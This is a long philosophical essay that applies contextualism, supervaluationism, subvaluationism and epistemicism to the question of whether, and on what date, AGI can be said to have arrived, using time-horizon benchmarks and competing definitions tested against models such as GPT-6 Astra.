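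Contextualists explain why the premise seems irresistible. When somebody compares the system of 3 May with that of 4 May, the comparison creates a context in which no boundary falls between them. The premise therefore looks true of any pair one checks, although no single context makes it true of the whole series. The date of arrival also varies with the context. People whose purposes put the boundary near 35 hours would date AGI to the end of 2026, and people who put it near 500 hours would date it to early 2028, without contradicting each other. The order in which people meet the systems may matter too, because someone who has followed every release from the weakest system up can get used to withholding the label "AGI", while someone who works back from a clear AGI can get used to applying it.

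On all four accounts, therefore, no one can know that AGI arrived on a specific day, such as 4 May 2027, unless a particular context or an agreed definition sets the threshold.

### Arriving without a date

Something can happen without happening on any particular day. A woman of forty was once a newborn and is now an adult, so she grew up at some stage, but even the most detailed diary would not show on which day. Likewise, Latin as spoken in Gaul turned into French at some stage between Cicero, who did not speak French, and Molière, who did. Historians can argue over the causes of that change and give rough dates for its stages, and the lack of a first day of French is no reason for them to doubt that the change happened.

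In each of these cases, the answer is clearly "no" at one time and clearly "yes" at a later one. This shows that the change took place and dates it to an interval. Higher-order vagueness makes the edges of the interval unclear too, but it is easy to choose safe ones by starting the interval at a system that nobody would call an AGI and ending it at one that nobody would deny is one. For many purposes, such as deciding whether a school curriculum needs rewriting, an interval of two years is precise enough. Where it isn't, people can pick a date and say that they have picked it, as legislators in many countries did when they set the age of majority at eighteen.

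AGI's arrival can be fast and important even if it is vague. In the simplified case, crossing the whole borderline zone takes two years, less time than many governments take to pass a law.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, expects no visible break in economic growth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. He said he had looked for AI, and then for computers and mobile phones, in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP). He couldn't see them, because each had spread so slowly that its effects were averaged into "the same exponential". He expects the same of AI, and told his host, Dwarkesh Patel, that the opposite view assumes "some discrete jump that has no historical precedent".

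Patel replied that AI able to replace human workers would differ from earlier inventions because it would be labour itself, as if billions of people had joined the workforce. He cited the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, saying that it raised economic growth from about 0.2% a year to 2%, yet a close look at 1770 or 1870 would have revealed no single key invention. Karpathy was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution but said he had no strong opinion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doesn't think Karpathy's position is defensible, partly because it seems to deny the premise that the systems in question are AGI.

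Patel's example is more useful here, whoever is right about growth. The Industrial Revolution happened and changed the growth rate, but it has no date. Karpathy predicts a GDP curve without a bend, which is compatible with AGI having clearly arrived, just as children become adults without a jump in height. He still expects the resulting world to be very strange to live in. A bend in GDP wouldn't date AGI's arrival either, because companies might take years to make use of a system that was already an AGI.

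### When a jump would supply the date

The daily series is partly artificial, because its growth rate of 0.6% a day is an average across separate releases. No public model improves by ten minutes overnight. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart on 20 February 2026, and its next addition was GPT-5.4 on 10 April. METR skips some models, so the real gaps between releases are shorter than its list suggests, but they are still much longer than a day.

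Some of the steps are large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12. At the rate METR reported in November, a gain of that size would take about four and a half months. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous summer, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had looked for big jumps and found none, despite several much larger training runs. Progress that year was still faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days instead of 185.

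A jump like the one to Opus 4.6 doesn't fix a date for AGI's arrival. In the simplified case, it takes the series from 5 hours, which is clearly not AGI, to 12 hours, which is just inside the borderline zone. A later jump from 500 hours to 2,000 would produce a system that is clearly AGI, but it would leave open whether AGI had already arrived. On all four accounts, a release day would be the day AGI arrived only if that single release took the series from below 10 hours to above 1,000. That is a gain of more than a hundredfold, and even the top of Cotra's interval would make the step to Opus 4.6 only about thirteenfold. After a hundredfold leap, the sorites argument would still be a puzzle about the word "AGI", since we could imagine the systems in between, but no actual system would have been a borderline case.

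Smaller jumps do shorten the list of candidate dates. If every release multiplied the horizon by 2.4, as Opus 4.6 roughly did, seven releases would raise it from 5 hours to more than 1,000. AGI would then have arrived on one of seven days, and a claim that it arrived on a day with no release would be false. This assumes that AGI arrives only when a model is publicly released. But a company has its model for some time before releasing it, and training changes a model in many small steps, so the series inside the laboratory has smaller jumps than the public series.

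Cotra also describes how a jump might happen. A month-long software project can usually be split into shorter pieces for several people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might divide up a project of any size while others did the pieces, and the horizon would go from 80 hours to something with no obvious limit. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project need a sense of the whole. Even if it did, the jump would start inside the borderline zone, and people could still argue about whether the 80-hour agents of the month before were AGI.

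Another objection is that a small gain in score can be a large gain in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If the task is making scientific breakthroughs, a system that goes from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally can do enormously more, though its score barely changes. This is a good reason to doubt a sorites argument whose steps are small only in score. To keep the second premise plausible, its defender has to choose steps that are small in everything that matters, and that may not always be possible. If a system became able to run a research programme unaided after one modest upgrade, people might well date AGI from that upgrade. But they would also have to agree that this ability was the one that mattered, and that the system already had everything else an AGI needs.

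### Uneven progress and several arrivals

That last condition is hard to meet, because different abilities advance at different times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons in areas beyond software, such as self-driving and computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its November 2026 tests included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

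The choice of tasks can move an arrival date much further than any choice between neighbouring days. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that models reached the same cutoff about eighteen months later on real work than on benchmarks. Naam thinks that horizons on real work are growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

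## Checking the claim against every acceptable definition

If a model meets one definition of AGI eighteen months before it meets another, people who use different definitions will disagree during that time about whether it is AGI. Supervaluationism handles such cases by counting a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable definition.

### The procedure

Fine (1975) gave an early and thorough statement of the theory in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. Keefe (2000) defended a form of it in the book *Theories of Vagueness*, arguing that it needs almost no departure from standard logic. To check the statement "GPT-6 Astra is an AGI", one can apply the theory in three steps.

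1. List the admissible precisifications of "AGI", meaning the exact definitions that respect the word's clear cases and logical connections.
2. Suppose that the word means exactly what the first definition says, and work out whether the statement is true. Do the same for each of the others.
3. If the statement is true every time, it is supertrue, and a supervaluationist calls it true. If it is false every time, it is superfalse, and a supervaluationist calls it false. If the results differ, it is neither.

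Fine calls this a principle of non-pedantry, because truth is secured "if it does not turn upon what one means". Someone who says that a pocket calculator is not an AGI doesn't have to choose a definition of AGI first, because the claim is true on every acceptable one.

The second step is harder than it looks because published definitions also contain vague words. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires an AGI to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work. Fine treats a partly exact definition like a vague word. A statement is true under the definition if it is true under every acceptable way of making the definition fully exact. "Most" could mean 51% of the work or 80%, but it couldn't mean 20%. We can therefore say that a system that outperforms humans at only a fifth of this work fails the charter's definition, without deciding exactly what "most" means.

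### Connections that every definition must respect

A statement about two systems can be plainly true even if both are borderline cases. Take the simplified case again, in which AGI depends only on the Remote Labor Index and any cutoff from 30% to 80% is admissible. Claude Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, is borderline, and so is an imaginary rival at 60%. But "if Fable 5.2 is an AGI, so is the rival" is true, because the rival meets every admissible cutoff that Fable 5.2 meets. Both systems qualify if the cutoff is 41.3% or lower, only the rival qualifies if it is above 41.3% but no higher than 60%, and neither qualifies if it is above 60%.

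Fine calls such links penumbral connections, because they hold in the penumbra, or half-shadow, of borderline cases. Some involve a single word. For example, if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs. Others involve two words. People could reasonably classify a blob on the border of red and pink as either colour, but not as both. "AGI" has connections of both kinds. If one system is an AGI, so is any system that is better in every relevant respect. No system is both an AGI and a narrow AI, so a company can't truthfully describe the same model as an AGI to investors and as a narrow tool to regulators. Either description might be defensible alone if the model is a borderline case, but the combination is false on every acceptable definition.

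Fine uses these connections to argue for his theory. The sentence "Fable 5.2 is an AGI and the rival is an AGI" joins two borderline statements with "and", as does "Fable 5.2 is an AGI and the rival is not". The first sentence is true with a cutoff of 35% and false with one of 50%, so it is borderline. The second sentence is false with every cutoff. Anyone who works out the status of such a sentence purely from the status of its parts has to treat these two alike, and so gets one of them wrong. Supervaluationists get both right because they check the whole sentence on each definition.

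They also conclude that "AGI is here or it is not" is true even when neither half is true, because every acceptable definition makes one half true, but not always the same half. This is hard to accept at first, since an "or" statement is normally true only if one of its halves is. Fine admits that the objection has force and responds with an example of ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing, and somebody says "John went to the bank or he didn't". That is true whichever kind of bank the speaker meant, although "John went to the bank" is true only if the speaker meant a river bank.

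The "or" statement is useful because it supports reasoning by cases. Bauschard (2026) argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI. A head teacher who agrees might reason that if AGI is here, her pupils' take-home essays need replacing, and that if it isn't, they still need replacing because existing models can write them. She can then replace them without deciding whether AGI is here.

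### Five definitions and GPT-6 Astra

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society, a research association, compared the model with proposed tests of general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. It lists Astra's scores, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 59.3% on a test called Agents' Last Exam. These scores are impressive, but they can't settle whether Astra is an AGI until somebody specifies what an AGI has to do. Five definitions show how much the answer depends on that specification.

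The first definition, from OpenAI's charter, requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The most direct evidence comes from the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where Anthropic's results give Astra about 21%. The index is more lenient than the charter because an AI's work passes if it is only as good as a professional's, and because the projects include only remote work. Freelance projects aren't a representative sample of all paid work, and Astra may do much better at programming than at architecture. Even so, a model that fails about four in five of these projects is far from outperforming people at most work.

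Astra also falls short on autonomy. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) gives Astra's time horizon as 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. The article also describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. On the charter's definition, then, "Astra is an AGI" is false. This could change soon, since scores on the index have risen quickly. But passing 50% on the index wouldn't be enough without evidence about other kinds of work.

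Chen and colleagues require breadth and depth comparable to a human's, and they judged in *Nature* that the leading models of early 2026 already had both. Astra is a stronger model, so the statement is true by their standard.

The ten tasks in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage are more demanding. Marcus and Brundage agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Four are tasks one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film, and two require expert skill, such as writing sound legal briefs. The other four, which would test the most capable people alive, are writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-level discovery, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Success at eight tasks therefore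 requires success at two or more of these four.

Marcus knew of no successes when Astra came out. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, one of its models generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Astra's work on the proof counts towards the last task, but the clarified version of the bet requires success on twenty papers out of twenty, from different areas of mathematics. The discovery doesn't count for Astra, because a more capable internal model made it. The AGI Society uses this example to warn against crediting one system with the work of several. The judges haven't ruled. Astra may well be able to do some of the easier tasks, but probably not eight.

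The fourth definition, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes AGI as a system that can learn "any skill a human can" as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize tests this with unfamiliar games that come without instructions. About 500 members of the public first played them, and ARC Prize counted the actions the median successful player took on each level. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra took fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

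But it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the situations in which people learn. Huxiu adds that Astra invents a compact notation for a game and then discards it, so what it learns doesn't accumulate from one task to the next. A person who learned that way would struggle to learn a trade. The evidence shows that Astra can learn some things as efficiently as people, but the definition requires it to learn "any skill" that efficiently.

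Finally, a psychometric standard compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. Fortune (2026) reports that a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety developed it from an established model of human intelligence, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Astra would presumably score higher. Todd doubted that GPT-5.4, released between GPT-5 and Astra, would match people in every area, since GPT-5 had been far behind them in speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing.

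| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Is Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Human-like breadth and depth of ability | They judged that earlier models already qualified | Yes |
| The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage | Success at eight | No known successes on 3 September; one relevant proof soon after | Probably not |
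| Skill acquisition (ARC Prize) | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | More efficient than the median player in simple games | Not shown |
| Psychometric | Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas | GPT-5 scored 57% | Unknown, probably not |

A supervaluationist who accepts all five definitions will say that "GPT-6 Astra is an AGI" is neither true nor false. The three uncertain rows can't change this, because one "yes" and one "no" already prevent agreement. Fable 5.2 gets the same verdict, since 41.3% is still less than half.

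Huxiu draws a stronger conclusion from the conflicting tests. It argues that the dispute would be over if a model had crossed the threshold, so the dispute shows that AGI hasn't arrived. Supervaluationists can agree that "AGI has arrived" isn't true if acceptable definitions give different results, but they would say that "AGI has not arrived" isn't true either. People could also keep disputing a clear case of AGI if some of them had a bad definition or hadn't looked at the evidence.

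### How the list changes the verdict

Removing one row can change the answer. Without Chen and colleagues' standard, no definition on the list clearly counts Astra as an AGI, and if the three uncertain rows all turn out to be "no", the statement is false. If Chen and colleagues' standard is the only one on the list, the statement is true. If the list contains their standard, skill acquisition and the psychometric standard, the answer depends on tests of Astra that would fill in the last two rows.

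Adding a definition can only remove a verdict, because a statement is true or false only if it comes out the same way on every acceptable definition. The AGI Society mentions the coffee test, attributed to Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Suppose someone who had relied on Chen and colleagues alone also accepts this test. Astra can't walk into a kitchen, so "Astra is an AGI" goes from true to neither true nor false. Adding the coffee test to the full list of five changes nothing, because those definitions already disagree about Astra.

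The result is therefore easy to rig through the choice of definitions, so each one needs a defence. Enthusiasts can leave out the demanding definitions, sceptics can leave out the lenient ones, and anyone who prefers no verdict can add an eccentric one.

The ten tasks are the easiest to challenge. Many people would readily call a machine an AGI if it matched one competent, well-read adult at everything, including learning a new job. But that machine would fail the bet, because hardly any adults could manage two of the four hardest tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage can reply that they only called passing strong evidence of generality, and a system can be general without that evidence. In that case the ten tasks are a useful test, but they don't belong on a list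 of definitions.

But the same imaginary machine may also rule out the definition in OpenAI's charter. One competent adult doesn't outperform humans at most kinds of paid work, so a machine with that adult's abilities doesn't either. If the machine is still a clear case of AGI, the charter's definition is inadmissible, and the list loses its only firm "no". OpenAI could answer that the machine is a borderline case, because an AGI should have the skills of many specialists. Whether the charter's definition is admissible therefore depends on whether people would call this imaginary machine a clear case of AGI.

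### One concept or several meanings

The procedure assumes that the definitions all sharpen one concept, but they might instead be separate meanings of "AGI", like the two meanings of "bank". Fine compares an ambiguous word to several pictures printed on top of one another, and a vague word to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it.

The history of the term suggests that the five definitions describe one idea. According to Huxiu, a group of researchers wanted a name in 2001 for the field's original ambition, because people were by then using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed. All five definitions exclude chess programs and spam filters, and all five would include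 a machine that could learn and do everything that any human can. Forrester notes that Marcus helped to develop both the psychometric definition and the ten tasks, which makes more sense if he was looking for different ways to define one idea than if the two meanings were unrelated.

Ordinary speech supports the same conclusion. An ambiguous word can change its meaning within a sentence, as when Scrooge walks along the bank on his way to the bank, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Lewis. By contrast, "Astra is an AGI but not an AGI" sounds contradictory unless the speaker adds whose standard she is using each time.

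The definitions don't all measure the same kind of thing. The charter's definition depends partly on the economy, so if office work became so cheap that most economically valuable work was nursing and building, a system could stop being an AGI without changing at all. This couldn't happen under the psychometric standard. Brockman also behaves like someone using an ambiguous word. He knows that other people define AGI differently but doesn't withdraw his view, whereas a port inspector who learns that her ferry is borderline seaworthy should withdraw hers.

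In general conversation, "AGI" seems to be a single vague concept, although a particular speaker or document can give it a more specific meaning. The five-row test therefore suits a claim made without a definition, such as Huang's "AGI has arrived". When a speaker has defined the term, a judge should use her definition.

If the definitions are separate meanings, there is no overall verdict on whether Astra is an AGI. It is one in Chen and colleagues' sense but not in the charter's, and a speaker may use either sense without misusing the word. She should tell her audience which sense she is using, but she needn't retract anything. "AGI is here or it is not" is guaranteed to be true only if "AGI" has the same meaning in both halves. Even a statement that is true in all five senses might not be true as it stands. The encyclopedia reports Michael Tye's objection that an ambiguous sentence of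 this kind would only have been true if somebody had settled what it meant.

### True on at least one definition

A company that wants to announce AGI might prefer subvaluationism, the more generous counterpart of supervaluationism. It counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one admissible precisification, and as false if it is false on at least one. By this rule OpenAI could truthfully announce that Astra is an AGI, because Astra meets Chen and colleagues' standard.

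Under this rule, OpenAI's critics would also be telling the truth, because "Astra is not an AGI" is true on the charter's definition. But "Astra is an AGI and Astra is not an AGI" isn't true on any definition. A subvaluationist therefore has to say that joining two truths with "and" doesn't always produce a truth.

Reasoning with "if" becomes unsafe too, as the following argument shows.

1. Astra is an AGI.
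2. If Astra is an AGI, it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.
3. So Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

The first premise is true on Chen and colleagues' standard, and the second is true on the charter's definition, which it restates. Both are therefore true by the subvaluationist's rule, but the conclusion is false. People could easily make this mistake with a real announcement, if a company relied on a lenient standard to declare that it had AGI and investors or workers drew the consequences that would follow from a demanding one. Supervaluationists avoid the problem because they don't grant the first premise.

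Subvaluationism still has serious defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hegel and illustrates it with a shopper in a revolving door, who is both inside and outside the building. Experiments suggest that ordinary speakers are about as willing to call a borderline case "both" as "neither", so neither theory is the only natural one.

Fine argues for "neither true nor false", on the grounds that making a word more precise should never turn a truth into a falsehood. People could make "AGI" precise in a way that excludes Astra, so "Astra is an AGI" can't have been true beforehand. This argument isn't decisive, because a subvaluationist will deny that truths must stay true when a word is made more precise. Fine allows that the dispute may be purely verbal, since what he calls true is what his opponent calls true and not false. The two sides can agree about every row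 of the table and still summarise it differently. The choice of summary matters in a press release, because most readers will take "true" to exclude "false".

### Objections to supervaluationism

One objection to supervaluationists is that they accept "some" statements without accepting any instance. In the daily series of improving systems, they say that some day was the first day of AGI, but they deny that this is true of any particular day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics question whether this is honest, because a supervaluationist who is pressed will add that there isn't really a sharp threshold. Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003) explains that Keefe answers by distinguishing the truth of the "some" statement from the truth of an instance.

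In some everyday cases, a "some" statement is true without being true of any particular thing. A merchant who has sold one bottle from a case of twelve owes the buyer a bottle, but there is no particular bottle that he owes. The comparison is limited because owing is a special kind of relation, while "some day was the first" looks like a plain statement about days. But anyone who denies that some day was the first has to change standard logic, which is also uncomfortable.

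Another objection is that nobody has the authority to decide which definitions are admissible. Forrester reports that Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and a company that drew up its own list of definitions would deserve the same complaint. Weatherson notes that Keefe says little about what makes a precisification acceptable, except that it must respect penumbral connections and that "admissible" is itself vague. The best reply is that nobody needs authority, because existing usage of "AGI" already excludes many definitions. Marcus, Huang and Brockman would all reject a definition that counted a chess program as AGI. But usage doesn't settle everything, as the imaginary machine with one adult's abilities shows.

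Fodor and Lepore go further in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, arguing that a borderline case leaves no admissible way to make a word exact. Suppose that a man with hair on a ninth of his head is borderline bald. Nobody could discover otherwise, they say, so his being borderline is part of what "bald" means. A definition that makes him bald violates that meaning, just as a definition that made something both red and pink would violate the meanings of those words. People may stipulate that he counts as bald, but they can stipulate almost anything, such as that ketchup counts as a vegetable in school lunches. If the meaning of "AGI" leaves Astra borderline, the argument implies that Chen and colleagues' standard and the charter's both change the word's meaning.

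Fine holds that the meaning of a word includes the ways people could make it more precise. Making a word more precise settles open cases without changing settled ones. Counting ketchup as a vegetable overturns a settled case, whereas counting Astra as an AGI doesn't. That difference seems real and is enough to separate reasonable definitions from unreasonable ones. But Fine has to treat "borderline" as an open question rather than an answer worth preserving, which Fodor and Lepore reject.

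The most technical objection is that truth can't be supertruth. It seems obvious that "Astra is an AGI" is true if and only if Astra is an AGI, and that "Astra is not an AGI" is true if and only if Astra is not an AGI. Supervaluationists accept that Astra either is an AGI or is not. It follows that one of the two statements is true, but supervaluationists say that neither is.

In Weatherson's account, Keefe responds by denying that the principle always holds. She thinks the usual arguments for it assume that every statement is true or false, which is the point in dispute. She keeps a weaker version, on which anyone who has established a statement may infer that it is true. But nobody has established either half of "Astra is an AGI or it is not", so the weaker version doesn't apply to either one. Keefe must therefore restrict reasoning by cases when it involves claims about what is true or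 definite. Weatherson objects that her replacement rules are too weak to prove even "if p, then p". The restrictions don't affect the head teacher's argument about essays, because it doesn't mention truth.

Fine's 1975 paper offers another solution, which is to allow a weaker notion of truth that does obey the obvious principle and reserve the ordinary word "true" for what is definitely true in the weaker sense. A judge who wants to avoid the argument about truth can report that Astra is neither definitely an AGI nor definitely something else. *Vague, So Untrue*, by contrast, denies that vague sentences are true at all, so even "a calculator is not an AGI" would not be strictly true.

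Fine has since given up the theory. *The Possibility of Vagueness* proposes instead that vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and not to any single case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone led step by step from a clear case to a clear non-case then has to suspend judgment somewhere along the way, but no particular case requires it. For AI, this means that nobody could avoid hesitating somewhere between the models of 2019 and a clear AGI, but a careful speaker wouldn't have to hesitate over Astra in particular.

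## Treating the cutoff as real but unknowable

Supervaluationists can leave GPT-6 Astra without a verdict only by restricting some ordinary reasoning about truth. Epistemicists keep all of that reasoning, since they hold that "Astra is an AGI" is either true or false, but we can't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, in the third century BCE, as an early holder of this view. Timothy Williamson defended it in "Vagueness and Ignorance" (1992) and his 1994 book, *Vagueness*. His *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* describes borderline cases as cases of "unavoidable ignorance for a special sort of reason". Even epistemicists admit that the view sounds implausible, so it needs good arguments.

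### The case for a hidden cutoff

Williamson argues that no statement can fall between true and false. He relies on the principle that caused trouble for supervaluationists, under which "Astra is an AGI" is true if and only if Astra is an AGI. If the statement were neither true nor false, Astra would be neither an AGI nor a non-AGI, which is a contradiction.

In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1994) shows how an opponent can avoid the contradiction. She can say that when "Astra is an AGI" is neither true nor false, "it is true that Astra is an AGI" is false. The two sentences are then true in the same cases but not false in the same cases, so "it is not true that Astra is an AGI" does not imply "Astra is not an AGI". Wright himself would avoid the contradiction earlier. He thinks that a borderline case is an open question, compatible with either answer, so nobody should have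 said that the statement was neither true nor false.

Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, offers a shorter argument that doesn't mention truth. Applied to Astra, its premises are that either Astra is an AGI or it isn't, and that we know neither that it is nor that it isn't. It follows that either Astra is an AGI and we don't know it, or Astra isn't one and we don't know that. Supervaluationists accept the premises, so they have to accept this conclusion, even though they deny that there is any particular fact we are missing.

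Epistemicists can also point out that rival theories have hidden boundaries. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, rejects epistemicism but thinks this is one of the strongest arguments for it. If some statements are neither true nor false, there is still a weakest system that we can truly call an AGI, and nobody can say which it is. If truth comes in degrees, there is a weakest system that is an AGI to degree 1. Someone who dislikes unknowable boundaries therefore gains little by switching to one of these theories, and gives up classical logic's simplicity and long record of success.

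### Why nobody could know where it is

Williamson explains our ignorance with a margin-for-error principle. If someone knows something, she couldn't easily have been wrong about it. A walker who correctly guesses that a tree is 21.4 metres tall doesn't know its height, because he would have guessed the same if it had been 21.6.

Suppose general capability is measured from 0 to 100, and "AGI" in fact applies only to systems at 70 or above, and to all of them. Under a simple version of the principle, if anyone knows that a system is an AGI, then a system one point lower is an AGI too. An expert who knew the cutoff would know that a system at 70 is an AGI, so by the principle a system at 69 would be one too. It isn't, so she can't know the cutoff.

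This makes sense for an expert who estimates capability from a demonstration and may be off by a point. It is less convincing if she has the exact score. As Dorr points out, a principle about similar situations can't explain our ignorance of a necessary truth, such as whether 100 grains can make a heap. Likewise, if a score of 70 is enough to count as AGI, it is enough in every similar situation.

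Williamson answers that the word "bald" could easily have meant something slightly different. If people had used it a little differently, it would have meant "bald\*", which has a slightly more demanding standard, and nobody would have noticed. The argument applied to the word "AGI" has five steps and uses invented figures.

1. "AGI" applies from 70 upwards.
2. The cutoff depends on how people use the word, and slight differences in use would have put it anywhere from 65 to 75.
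3. The expert wouldn't have noticed such a difference. She would still have judged that a system at 72 is an AGI.
4. With a cutoff of 73, 74 or 75, her judgment would have been false.
5. So she could easily have been wrong, and she doesn't know that the system at 72 is an AGI, even though it is one.

The same reasoning applies to every score from 65 to 74. At 75 or above, "this is an AGI" would have been true with any of these cutoffs, so vagueness doesn't prevent the expert from knowing it. Below 65, she can know that a system isn't an AGI. The edges of this borderline zone are hidden for the same reason as the cutoff. If the cutoff had been 75, with the same five-point margin, she would have needed a score of 80 to know that a system was an AGI. So she can know that a system at 77 is an AGI without being able to know that she knows it.

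Wright objects that the margin-for-error argument explains only part of our ignorance. It explains why nobody can know that the cutoff falls between 69 and 70. But nobody can know that it *doesn't* fall between 72 and 73 either, and the simple principle doesn't explain why, since systems at 71, 72 and 73 are all AGIs. The version based on use can explain this, but only if a slight difference in use could easily have put the cutoff at 73.

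Other critics attack the explanation more generally. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) grant for most of the paper that vague words have sharp cutoffs, but find Williamson's account of our ignorance unsatisfactory. *Williamson's master argument on vagueness* (2004) argues that the principles behind Williamson's argument undermine one of its premises. If these critics are right, "AGI" might still have an exact cutoff, but epistemicists would need another explanation of why nobody can find it.

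### What follows for AGI

Epistemicists answer the sorites argument by holding that if progress continues until some system is clearly an AGI, then one system was the first. That system may already exist. A company could release it as a routine update without anyone, including the company, knowing it was the first AGI.

No panel of experts could know the answer in a close case. Adding members helps when their mistakes are independent, as when people at a fair guess the weight of an ox. But these experts all learned the word from the same community, so if that community had used it slightly differently, they could all have been wrong together. In the worked example, a panel can know that a system at 90 is an AGI, but if it votes unanimously that a system at 72 is one, it is right by luck. A contract can still make the panel's vote binding, whether or not the panel knows the answer.

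Dorr discusses an argument in which all-knowing judges are each told to say "yes" if and only if a system is an AGI. If they all obey, they all give the same answer, which suggests that there was an answer to know. Dorr replies that if the system is borderline, it is also borderline whether a judge who says "yes" has obeyed. Even all-knowing, cooperative judges might therefore give different answers.

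Two sincere people who mean the same thing by "AGI" can't both be right if one says that Astra is an AGI and the other denies it, but the one who is wrong may not be at fault. Wright thinks it essential to vagueness that competent people can disagree about marginal cases without either having bad eyesight, poor information or a faulty grasp of the word. He notes that epistemicists can accept this and still hold that one of them is mistaken. In a close case neither person knows the answer, so neither should assert one.

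### What could fix an exact cutoff

The hardest objection to epistemicism is that it is difficult to explain what sets the cutoff. Nobody decided that AGI begins at 70, and no known law of nature puts a boundary there. Only the way people use the word seems to be left, and it is hard to see how a finite, untidy collection of remarks could set the cutoff at 70 rather than 71.

Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, set out Williamson's replies. He holds that meaning depends on use, in that two words can't differ in meaning unless people use them differently. But use may fix meaning in an "unsurveyably chaotic way", and there may be no formula for working out the meaning from the use. The cutoff needn't be where most speakers would put it. He adds that if use counts equally for and against applying a word, the statement that applies it is not true and therefore false.

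The point about dependence is too weak to answer the objection. Keefe compares it to a rule that identical exam scripts must get the same mark, which doesn't determine the pass mark. The rule for ties does more, because it settles cases that use leaves open. But if people could see that use was evenly balanced over Astra, they could infer that Astra isn't an AGI, and the answer would no longer be unknowable. Williamson therefore has to say that people can't recognise a tie. That fits his view that nobody can survey the whole pattern of use, but it also means that nobody can check the rule against an example.

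The rule could instead favour truth. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, imagines an ideal jury of competent speakers and counts a statement as true unless they agree that it is false. If the jury split over Astra, Watson's rule would make "Astra is an AGI" true, while Williamson's might make it false. But Watson's rule would also make "Astra is not an AGI" true, so Watson would have to restrict it.

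Watson mainly proposes that messy use produces a messy boundary. He compares the borderline zone to a grey area on wallpaper printed entirely in tiny black and white dots. Every point is either black or white, but no line separates the two colours. Similarly, systems at 71 and 73 might be AGIs while a system at 72 might not be. This keeps every statement true or false without a sharp cutoff, but it has a serious drawback: a system could be an AGI while another system that was better in every relevant respect was not.

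### Whether "AGI" is a harder case than "bald"

"AGI" seems to have much less use that could fix a cutoff than "bald" does. People have used "bald" for centuries, often for borderline cases. "AGI" dates from 1997, and for most of its history no system came close enough to make anyone unsure whether it qualified. Now that some do, people use the word in conflicting ways.

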